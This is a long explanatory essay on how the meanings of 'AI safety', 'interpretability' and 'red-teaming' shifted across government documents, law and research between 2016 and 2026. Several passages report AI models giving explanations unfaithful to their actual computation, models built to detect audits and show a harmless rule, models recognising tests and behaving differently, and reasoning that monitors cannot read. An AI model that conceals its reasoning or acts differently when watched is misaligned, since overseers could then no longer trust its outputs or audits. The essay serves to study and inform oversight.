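Using one word for both safety and security may make joint declarations easier to agree on. China and Germany both joined the Bletchley Declaration, and a Chinese official can read its "safety risks" as risks to *anquan*, the word that also appears in the Chinese term for national security. Delegations with different worries can therefore accept the same sentence. But if governments later promised to share information about *anquan*, a British official might expect test results on unreliable models while a Chinese colleague expected reports of threats to the state, and neither would have misread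 the text. It is hard to say how often this has happened. British usage has moved closer to Chinese and German since Kyle put losing control of AI under "security".

### What the change gained and lost

The best argument for the new names is that they helped the institutes survive, and it is more convincing for the United States. An administration that disliked the word "safety" kept a body that tested AI models, and that body's agreements with companies were in place when models like Mythos appeared. Nobody can know whether it would have closed under its old name, but Cruz's remarks suggest that the name had become a liability.

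There is less evidence for this in Britain, where the government that renamed the institute had shown no wish to close it. The former AI Safety Institute reported funding of £66 million a year in 2026, and in October the government promised an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. By then, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, and these incidents probably helped increase the institute's budget more than its new name did.

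A narrower remit is also more practical. A few hundred scientists can't test for every harm that AI might cause, and they have unusual access to the most advanced models, so it makes sense for them to concentrate on dangers that only those models pose. But the institute has followed this principle only loosely, since its agenda still includes the effects of AI on the economy and on people's opinions.

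The main objection came from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who feared that a whole range of harms would go unaddressed. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. He may have been thinking of cases like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority's software helped to wrongly single out families for fraud checks. The AI Safety Institute would probably not have prevented such cases even before its name changed, because it concentrated on the most advanced models. The loss is clearer for chatbots that millions of people use, because the institute already had the access and staff to test them for bias.

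Secrecy is another drawback. Speaking in Munich about the institute's tests on models from different countries, Kyle said Britain would share the results with allies, but "we can't discuss these results publicly". There are good reasons not to publish instructions for an attack, but researchers can't check unpublished results, and customers can't use them to choose a safer product.

The word "security" also doesn't specify who is protecting whom from what. Ferren, in his part of Ferren and Nguyen, recounts that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February 2026 because the company would not waive its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Those restrictions were meant to prevent harm from AI, which the British government had called "AI safety" in 2023, but the Pentagon treated them as a threat to security.

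## How did interpretability become a demand for explanations?

Researchers mostly use "interpretability" to mean the study of how a model produces its outputs, while many officials use it to mean whether a person can make sense of an output. Both could be described as "explaining the model", which is probably why people confused them. Nobody announced this change in meaning, whereas the British government announced its switch from "safety" to "security" in a press release.

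### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's neural network assesses a loan application. The applicant owes €14,000 on credit cards, missed a payment two years ago and moved house last spring. The network estimates a 12% chance of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 10%.

A researcher who studies the model's internals would look for the parts of the network that produced the 12% estimate. She might find a unit that becomes active when a large card debt and a recent move occur together. She could switch it off, run the application again and see the estimate fall to 9%. She would report that the network has learned a mechanism that raises the estimate for that combination, and that the bank would have lent the money without this unit.

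An explanation tool can work without examining the network's internals. One common kind makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the application, records the network's estimate for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. Starting from 5% for a typical applicant, the formula might add four percentage points for the card debt, two for the missed payment and one for the move. The formula approximates how the network behaves for applications close to this one. Because it adds up separate contributions, it can't show what the researcher found, that the move matters only in combination with the debt.

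A loan applicant has a legal right to reasons for the bank's decision. In the EU, the reasons must be good enough for the applicant to understand the decision and challenge it. The bank might write that a computer scored the application, that card debt counted most, and that the bank would have lent if the debt had been below €9,000. An applicant who paid off half the debt last month would then know to send the bank proof of the payment. Information about the researcher's unit would not help the applicant do this.

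The bank could supply any one of these without the others. It could know how the network works and still send a useless letter, or send a good letter when nobody has looked inside the network.

### DARPA and its end users

In August 2016, two months before the White House published its research plan, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited proposals for a four-year programme. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) aimed to "enable end users to understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. One of its examples was an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an AI system recommended investigating some activity.

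DARPA traced the problem to the success of machine learning. Early AI programs reasoned by logic, using symbols that people could more or less read. A program could print a trace of its steps, which became the basis for an explanation, so the mechanism and the explanation were nearly the same thing. Programs that learn from data build their own internal representations, which work better but don't come with a readable trace.

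DARPA suggested three approaches. Researchers could change how deep networks learn, so that the features inside them are easier to explain. They could use simpler kinds of model, which DARPA called "interpretable models", although these were often less accurate. Or they could treat any model as a black box, experiment with it and infer an approximate model that people can follow, as the tool in the loan example does. DARPA hoped that tools of this last kind might "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. But a plausible explanation can be false, and an analyst who receives one may trust the system too much.

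DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) described the intended user as "a domain expert, but not a machine learning or AI expert". At a bank, this would be the loan officer, not the researcher who wants to understand the mechanism or the applicant who wants to contest the result. DARPA funded work on mechanisms as one means among several, but judged success by whether a person with average expertise could use the system better.

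### Does EU law contain a right to explanation?

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016. In a widely read paper that year, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, then at Oxford, argued that the regulation would effectively create a "right to explanation" for people affected by an algorithm's decision. They wrote partly for computer scientists and presented the law as a reason to design algorithms that people can explain.

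Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied that no such right existed. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general, which a company can do before it makes any decision, from explaining a particular decision, which it can do only afterwards. The GDPR's articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and Wachter and her colleagues took this to mean the general explanation. An explanation of "the decision reached" appears only in a recital, which isn't binding on its own. The European Parliament had wanted to include it in an article, but that proposal didn't survive the negotiations.

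On their reading, the bank would only have to tell every applicant that it considers income, debts and payment history, while Goodman and Flaxman's reading would require it to tell this applicant why the application failed.

CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* recounts how an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had given the customer a poor automated credit rating. In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was reached in that individual case. Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the "procedure and principles" it had applied, so that people could understand which of their data it had used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score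 workings, top EU court says* (2025). Handing over the algorithm would not have been enough, since few customers could have understood it. The judges suggested that a company might instead tell people how much different data would have changed the result.

Goodman and Flaxman were broadly right about the outcome, which came nine years later. But the Court recognised a right to reasons, which doesn't require anyone to find a mechanism. A researcher's account of a mechanism might fail for the same reason as the algorithm.

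### Two words change places

NIST's January 2023 risk management framework treats "explainable and interpretable" as one characteristic of a trustworthy system but defines the two words separately. Explainability refers to "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability refers to the meaning of a system's output in the context of its intended purpose. More briefly, NIST says explainability can show how a system made a decision, and interpretability can show why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user.

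A safety researcher would expect NIST to use the two terms roughly the other way round, because the research field calls the study of mechanisms interpretability and NIST calls it explainability. For the refused loan, NIST's explainability would cover the unit that reacts to debt and a recent move. Its interpretability would cover what the 12% means, which is a predicted risk of default that exceeds the bank's limit.

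NIST had its own reasons for this. In 2021 it published a study by the engineer David Broniatowski, who drew on psychology to argue that people make decisions more from the gist of information than from its details. An accurate description of an algorithm gives the details, but to act on an output, a user also needs to know what it means for the purpose at hand. Broniatowski called this "interpretability". The distinction is sensible and he defined his terms, but researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks define them differently.

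The US research plan of May 2023 used "interpretability" in much the same way as NIST. The National Science and Technology Council called explainability and effective auditing difficult technical problems, but said that solving them was only part of the challenge. Users also had to be able to "make sense of system behavior in context (i.e., interpretability)". This requires knowing where the model operates, who needs the explanation and how best to convey it. Because people overestimate how well others understand them, the council concluded that interpretability "will require fundamental research into communications".

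An official who funded interpretability on that definition would pay psychologists to test refusal letters on bank customers. The tests could be worth the money, but nobody would learn anything about the network from them.

The same plan uses the word differently four pages later. The chapter on safety and security lists "trade-offs between interpretability and accuracy" among the open questions. Better communication with users doesn't make a model less accurate, so "interpretability" here must mean a property of the model itself, as it did in DARPA's "interpretable models". The list came from a workshop report, and apparently nobody checked it against the definition in the ethics chapter.

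### What the AI Act requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act deal with explanation, and neither requires anyone to study a system's internals. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them) to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so a company that sells the loan network would have to tell the bank what a 12% estimate means, how accurate such estimates are and when to distrust them. This requirement is close to what NIST calls interpretability. It protects the applicant only indirectly, because the information goes to the bank.

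Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person significantly affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken" (RGPD, *Article 86*). The European Commission's original proposal had no such right, according to a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc. Consumer groups asked for one, and BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) presents Article 86 as a success for their campaign. The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*).

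AlgoSoc asks in its commentary whether Article 86 adds anything if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation. The Court has since confirmed that the GDPR does contain one, and Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR's right covers decisions that a machine makes alone and, since a 2023 ruling, scores on which a lender relies heavily. Article 86 still adds something, because it also covers a refusal by a loan officer who weighs the network's estimate against other things.

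However, the phrase "main elements of the decision taken" could let a bank explain too little. The decision is the bank's, so the bank might argue that its main element was the score. An applicant who learns only that the score was too low can't challenge much. BEUC wants the explanations to let consumers contest decisions effectively, as the Court required under the GDPR. A court would probably read Article 86 in that light, but the wording also allows the bank's reading.

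### The research meaning returns

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has a section called "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". It opens by stating that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and explains that technologists often can't tell why a model produced a specific output. The section uses interpretability in its research sense, whereas the federal plan of two years earlier had mostly used the word to mean communication. Officials proposed a technology programme under DARPA, together with NIST's testing centre and the National Science Foundation, and wanted the next national research plan to prioritise the subject. The section doesn't mention a budget.

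The Action Plan repeats an argument DARPA made in 2016, when the agency warned that the usefulness of AI systems to the military "will be limited by the machine's inability to explain" itself. According to the plan, unpredictable models are hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake, and research breakthroughs would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential" there. The plan aims to increase the use of models, whereas researchers who fear an AI takeover want to read a model's internals to learn whether they should stop using it. The same research could serve both purposes, but they would conflict if it found something alarming.

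Companies had already drawn some attention to interpretability. In April 2025, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn how little developers understand their own systems. The Action Plan's opening lines make the same point. But Amodei mainly asked governments for light disclosure rules and for export controls to buy time, and the headline recommendations that Anthropic had sent the White House in March covered matters such as security testing and energy. Neither called for a DARPA programme. Blockchain News' *White House unveils AI Action Plan to bolster US leadership* reports that Anthropic praised the plan's priority on interpretability after publication, but this does not show that the company was responsible for it. It seems likely that the essay helped make the problem familiar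 in Washington and that DARPA's own history suggested what to do about it.

Commentators disagreed about how significant the section was. *Seven key features of Trump's AI plan*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, placed it "at the heart" of the plan. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, discussed interpretability among the "high-stakes gaps" that the plan overlooks. The plan gives interpretability its own heading, so this description is odd unless the complaint was that a research programme is not enough.

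| Document | Term | What it asks for | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's programme, 2016 | Explainable AI | An account of decisions that helps people use the system; approximations count | A trained user |
| GDPR, as the Court read it in 2025 | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Reasons | The person affected |
| NIST's framework, 2023 | Explainability | A description of the mechanism | Depends on the person's role |
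| NIST's framework, 2023 | Interpretability | What an output means | The user |
| US research plan, 2023 | Interpretability | Behaviour that makes sense in context | The user |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Interpreting the output | Enough information to use the output properly | The deployer |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation | Reasons | The person affected |
| US Action Plan, 2025 | Interpretability | The mechanism | Researchers, and through them the military |

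### Do explanations match what the model computed?

An approximation can be badly wrong, and someone can make it wrong on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), a paper on two popular explanation tools, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues trained a model on data about German loan applicants and had it decide by sex. The tools feed a model altered applications, which often look slightly unnatural. The researchers added a detector for such applications and made the model apply a harmless rule to them. The tools then reported the harmless rule. The same weakness can also mislead an honest bank, because the tools partly measure how the model treats applications that no real person would send.

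Language models can explain their answers in words, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. It found two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, an explanation it had learned from human text.

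In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, slipped hints into multiple-choice questions to test the reasoning that models write down before they answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

Those models are old now, and newer ones may be harder to read in this way. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a bank let a language model assess applications and then asked it why it refused one, the bank would get a fluent answer that might have little to do with the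 refusal.

### How much of a network can anyone read?

If explanations can mislead, the obvious alternative is to examine the mechanism directly, and 2026 brought a debate about how far that is possible. Researchers had long thought that most neurons, the small computing units inside a network, were hard to understand because each one seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead of the neurons.

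In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the need for this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which found that plain neurons describe a computation as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped to establish the old view, but now thinks the field misread its main examples. The cat-and-car neuron was apparently responding to a V shape that both have in common. Other neurons develop new uses from old ones. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

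Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could explain about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying too heavily on the 90% figure, because it depends on how much weak activity one includes and what counts as a single job.

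Two later papers support part of this with experiments. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. From a description alone, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier than telling apart two similar passages. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several meanings.

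Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output rather than at what makes it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they report that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron can still add different concepts at different times. One contributes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Its contribution is clear each time, but an auditor who saw only that the neuron was active wouldn't know which John was involved.

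The sceptics have reasonable replies. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford regarded the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is like having a labelled parts list for an engine, which helps a lot but doesn't tell you how the engine runs.

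A model also has a great many parts to interpret. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off all but the strongest 7.8% of neuron activity with little damage to the model's predictions. That still leaves 320 active neurons in every layer for each token (a word or part of a word), or 160,000 activations per layer for a loan application of 500 tokens. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. If that trend continues, the models that worry regulators most will take the most work to interpret, even if every neuron makes sense.

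*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image model, a statistical summary of many neurons together gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand than those based on individual neurons. Cammarata would presumably answer that neurons are more readable in newer designs, since he found that almost none were readable in the last layer of one early image model, but nearly all were after ordinary improvements to its design.

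Researchers can already use partial knowledge of how a model works. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons that detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained for the task. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it rather than remove it. A regulator would want to know this, and testing only the model's answers could miss it.

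Meanwhile, the companies' own teams have become less ambitious about understanding everything. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported in December 2025 that its researchers had moved from complete reverse-engineering to problems on which they could measure progress. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic a year later, towards monitoring models and finding the causes of particular incidents. The Action Plan therefore called for breakthroughs in understanding at about the time two of the leading teams were turning to narrower work. This might be a good reason to fund the long-term research publicly, or a sign that the people who know the problem best don't expect a quick solution.

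### Reasons without reading internals

Companies can still meet these legal duties. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders have had to give their main reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and they have done so without examining the inside of a neural network. In the Austrian case, the scoring company didn't have to publish its algorithm, and CDBF notes that when a company claims business secrecy, an authority or court can see the information and weigh the interests involved.

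Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, proposed a practical form of one in 2017 with the computer scientist Chris Russell. It tells people what would have had to be different for the decision to change, like the bank's statement that it would have lent if the debt had been below €9,000. The bank can check this by running the application again with the lower figure. The check works equally well on a simple formula, a neural network or a language model, and it doesn't depend on what the model claims about itself. (A language model may give different answers on different runs, so the bank would have to repeat the test.)

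The law regulates a bank's decision, and the bank chooses the model, so if it still can't find reasons it trusts, it can switch to a simpler model. DARPA thought that simpler models usually predict less well, but the loss of accuracy may be small for a decision based on a few dozen facts about a person's finances.

This reply is convincing for the applicant's letter, but it doesn't cover everything the law forbids. The statement about the €9,000 can be true while the network also penalises people who live in certain districts, and ethnicity may be the reason the districts differ. The reasons given to one applicant won't reveal that, so an auditor would have to compare thousands of decisions. The auditor could do this too without reading the network's internals, provided they can get the data.

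Testing from outside is more limited when a model might behave differently because it is being tested. A loan network can't detect an audit, but the most capable language models sometimes recognise a test, and then good outputs are weaker evidence of how they behave otherwise. Here the research meaning of interpretability does matter, because someone has to examine what the model computes as well as what it answers. Articles 13 and 86 weren't written for that case, and a company could comply with both without learning whether its model behaves differently when tested.

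## How did red-teaming become a safety test that regulators ask for?

At the start of 2023, "red team" mostly meant a group of people who played the enemy in a war game or broke into a company's computers with its permission. By the end of October, President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to require AI developers to report how their most powerful models performed in red-team tests. Officials moved from the old meaning to the new one in three documents published within six months.

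### Three wordings

The US research plan of May 2023 discusses red-teaming in its section on protecting AI systems from attack. The National Science and Technology Council had in mind an exercise in which "trusted partners act as adversaries in a simulated compromise attempt". This is ordinary cybersecurity practice with an AI system as the target. The exercise would not cover a chatbot that insults a customer without provocation, because nobody has attacked it. The council expected red-teaming to reveal only some risks and suggested mathematical modelling for others. It also described the question of how much testing is enough before release as fundamental, and neither of the next two documents answers it.

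In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised internal and external red-teaming "in areas including misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". They would check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or find holes in software, what it could do when connected to other systems, whether it could copy itself, and whether it was biased. Most of these are harms a model could do to people, whereas the research plan was about people harming models. The companies also agreed to draw on independent experts, so a red team could now include specialists, such as biologists, who had no experience of breaking into computers.

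The commitments don't define red-teaming, and readers supplied their own definitions. JD Supra's legal summary, *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI*, said the companies would use it "to verify AI safety". SSTI, an organisation that promotes technology-based economic development, described it as a test done without the knowledge of the team that made the system. Neither idea is in the commitments. They call red-teaming "an open area of scientific inquiry" and acknowledge that weaknesses may remain "even after robust red-teaming", which is why the companies also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that the commitments also don't specify who will audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

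The July promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) repeated the red-teaming promise but compared each new model with the same company's best existing one. This was stricter for a company well behind OpenAI, because such a company could have released several models without reaching the July threshold.

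The third document, the White House's *Executive Order 14110*, signed on 30 October 2023, defines red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws. Its first example of a flaw is "harmful or discriminatory outputs". The definition also covers unforeseen undesirable behaviour and "limitations", which could presumably include poor arithmetic.

| Document | Wording | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Research plan, May 2023 | "trusted partners act as adversaries in a simulated compromise attempt" | AI systems as a target for an existing security exercise |
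| Company commitments, July 2023 | Red-teaming for "misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns" | Harms that a model does to others; experts from outside security |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" | Discriminatory outputs and limitations, in a formal definition; adversarial methods usual but not essential |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "adversarial testing", undefined | A legal duty to carry out the tests |

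### The contest at DEF CON

Between the commitments and the order, more than 2,000 people tried red-teaming at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. When the White House announced the event in May, an unnamed official told reporters that red-teaming had been "very successful in cybersecurity for identifying vulnerabilities" and that the government was adapting it to language models, according to CyberScoop's *Coming to DEF CON 31*. The National Science Foundation's computing directorate and the Congressional AI Caucus also supported the organisers at the AI Village, the part of the conference devoted to AI.

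The contest offered 20 challenges, according to Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023). One was to make a chatbot reveal a credit card number that it should have kept secret, which is close to a traditional security test. Most of the other challenges described in news reports did not resemble security tests. KQED reported that participants earned 20 points for a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for bias against a particular group. Setting these scores required a judgment about how much each failure should count, although the points may have reflected difficulty rather than harm.

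The organisers counted 2,244 participants and more than 165,000 messages, or about 74 messages per person, including the models' replies (Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*). Eight developers supplied models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Participants found that models discriminated against a job candidate because of caste and referred to a 28th amendment to the US Constitution, which has 27 (*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*). One Stanford student entered five times and achieved two of the four winning scores, so persistence seems to have mattered as well as a fresh point of view.

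CyberScoop concluded that the contest had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems and that building a red-teaming industry would not be easy. The contest was less useful for comparing risks because it rewarded people for finding failures, so the results couldn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

Officials soon described the event differently than they had in May. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, wrote for the White House science office about protecting Americans "from harm and discrimination". According to ExecutiveGov, he recommended outside red-teaming to detect bias and privacy problems, and noted that it was common in cybersecurity but not yet in AI. Shivaram (2023), in *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers*, reported that one participant, the technology entrepreneur Kelsey Davis, was elated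 to see blatant racism on her screen. Her discovery probably would not have counted as a "compromise" under the research plan's wording.

The contest may have encouraged the officials who wrote the October order to include discriminatory outputs. But the July commitments already listed bias, so the idea didn't originate with the contest.

CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that participants in a second contest, held the following year, had to find flaws missing from the model card, a document that describes what a model should do and where it falls short. The judges could decide more easily what counted as a flaw because they could compare a model's behaviour with a written description.

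### What companies had to report

The order defined red-teaming broadly, but the reporting duty it created was much narrower. Within 90 days, the Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Until officials set other criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence.

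The companies had to report to the federal government on their training plans, on who held the finished model's weights, and on how they protected both. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done in response. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for the tests. Until then, the order listed the subjects on which companies had to report any results they had:

- help for people outside governments who want biological weapons
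- the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses in software
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- a model's ability to copy itself or spread

Discrimination is not on the list. Tests showing that a company's model rejected job applicants by caste would count as "AI red-teaming" under the order's definition, but the interim rules didn't clearly require the company to tell the government about them. The wording also seems to require companies to report tests but not to carry them out, since it covers the results of testing "that the company has conducted".

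The reporting clause also changes the meaning of red-teaming. The order defines it as a search for flaws, but the clause refers to a model's "performance" in red-team testing and to "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests", as if the model were taking an exam. A company can improve a model's performance by fixing only the flaws the testers found, leaving the others in place.

People later remembered the duty as broader than it was. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) quotes the order as requiring developers to "share the results of all red-team safety tests". That wording probably comes from the White House's summary of the order. It isn't in the order's reporting section, which refers to "relevant" tests under NIST's guidance.

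President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about a year after the deadline for imposing the reporting requirement. That ended the instruction to collect reports and left the order's definition of red-teaming without official force. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but hadn't finished it. The July 2023 commitments were separate from the order. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues, so by those terms the commitments still applied after the revocation, though nobody could enforce them.

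### "Adversarial testing" in the EU

The EU's AI Act makes the testing itself compulsory. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, but the provider can contest that presumption.

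The Act doesn't define adversarial testing, but the annex on documentation gives red-teaming as an example of it. The American order instead treated red-teaming as the broader term, with adversarial methods as the usual way to do it. Suppose a company asks a model the same 500 questions about job candidates, changing only the names, and compares the answers. This could count as red-teaming under the order because it is a structured search for flaws. It is harder to call it adversarial testing, since nobody is playing an opponent or trying to make the model fail.

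The EU therefore kept more of the original meaning, mostly by choosing a different word. It also made adversarial testing one part of a wider evaluation, so a provider can't satisfy the article with a red team alone. But neither the law nor the order specifies how many testers a company needs, how long they should work or what result would be bad enough to delay a release.

### What companies do under the name

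Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, with models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and at DEF CON, to see what developers meant by red-teaming in practice. The exercises had little in common. Two ran for six or seven months before release, while paid crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some teams were made up of selected experts, others of members of the public or other language models. Short sessions affected the results because testers under time pressure kept returning to the kinds of failure that were easiest to produce.

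All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only half produced published examples of harmful behaviour, although one team released its full set of 38,961 attempts. Outsiders often could not tell whether a company had fixed what its testers found. Feffer and colleagues found these exercises in public reports, so private practice may have been better or worse.

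Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by the risks studied. They judged that 69 papers studied risks people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 studied risks everyone agrees on, such as leaks of private data. The rest covered both kinds or neither. They concluded that researchers were neglecting the agreed risks. That conclusion depends heavily on the categories, which have little to do with how serious a harm is. Bomb-making instructions count as a disputed risk because some people would accept them in some contexts, while insecure computer code counts as an agreed one. The count does show how much of this research depends on somebody's values.

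Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, are mainly concerned with whose values those are. They compare red-teaming to the early days of social media, when platforms relied on their own engineers to judge harmful posts and underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. Most of the more than 50 outside experts OpenAI consulted about GPT-4 came from cybersecurity or from "trust and safety", the industry's name for policing content. Such experts may not recognize an insult in a dialect they don't speak, even if they know a lot about fraud.

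Gillespie and colleagues also consider how red-teaming affects the testers. A tester may have to imagine being a trafficker or a racist, and then read what the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues expect testers to suffer some of the injuries that content moderators have, including post-traumatic stress, and possibly guilt at having played the part. Their essay doesn't report a new study, and they say that little research on red-teamers exists. None of the official wordings of 2023 mentions the testers' welfare.

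*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) gives better evidence about daily work, from interviews with 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China. Eleven described testing that began only after the software was finished. By then, fixing a serious flaw was expensive, and managers didn't always want testers to find one. One tester's team interfered with the core functions of a weather-prediction system, and the defenders couldn't fix the weakness. The managers were furious and stopped the exercise. "They want the blue team [the defenders] to win," the tester said. On a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

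Several interviewees also felt that official rules had narrowed their work. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and had to check whether the chatbot would produce any of them. A tester at a social media company said that the team's discussions never went beyond its assigned keywords. Ren and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, so the study can't show how common these problems are, even in China. But it suggests that if regulators adopt the precise definitions that critics of the American order wanted, companies may test only what those definitions cover.

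*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that the term has become too narrow. It says that military red teams questioned a whole plan, including whether it was a good idea, while AI red teams mostly look for faults in a finished model. The paper proposes that red-teaming start before anyone writes code, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue until the system is retired.

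This account and the history of 2023 are both right, though they seem to conflict. Red teams began to look for more kinds of harm, but they examined a model instead of a whole plan. A hospital's red team, for example, might spend weeks checking a diagnostic chatbot for racist answers and never ask what doctors will do when it is wrong. Majumdar and colleagues make a good case for asking such questions. But their definition would be even harder to enforce as law than the order's, because almost any careful criticism of a project would count as red-teaming.

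### What a clean test means

Red-teaming can show that a system has flaws but can't show that it has none, because testers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place or stopped too early.

A model that passes thousands of tests can still fail often once many people use it. If it fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of other uses, the chance that *n* tests all miss the failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After 20,000 tests without a failure, *p* could still be about 0.00015, since at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If people send the model 100 million messages a day, it could fail about 15,000 times a day.

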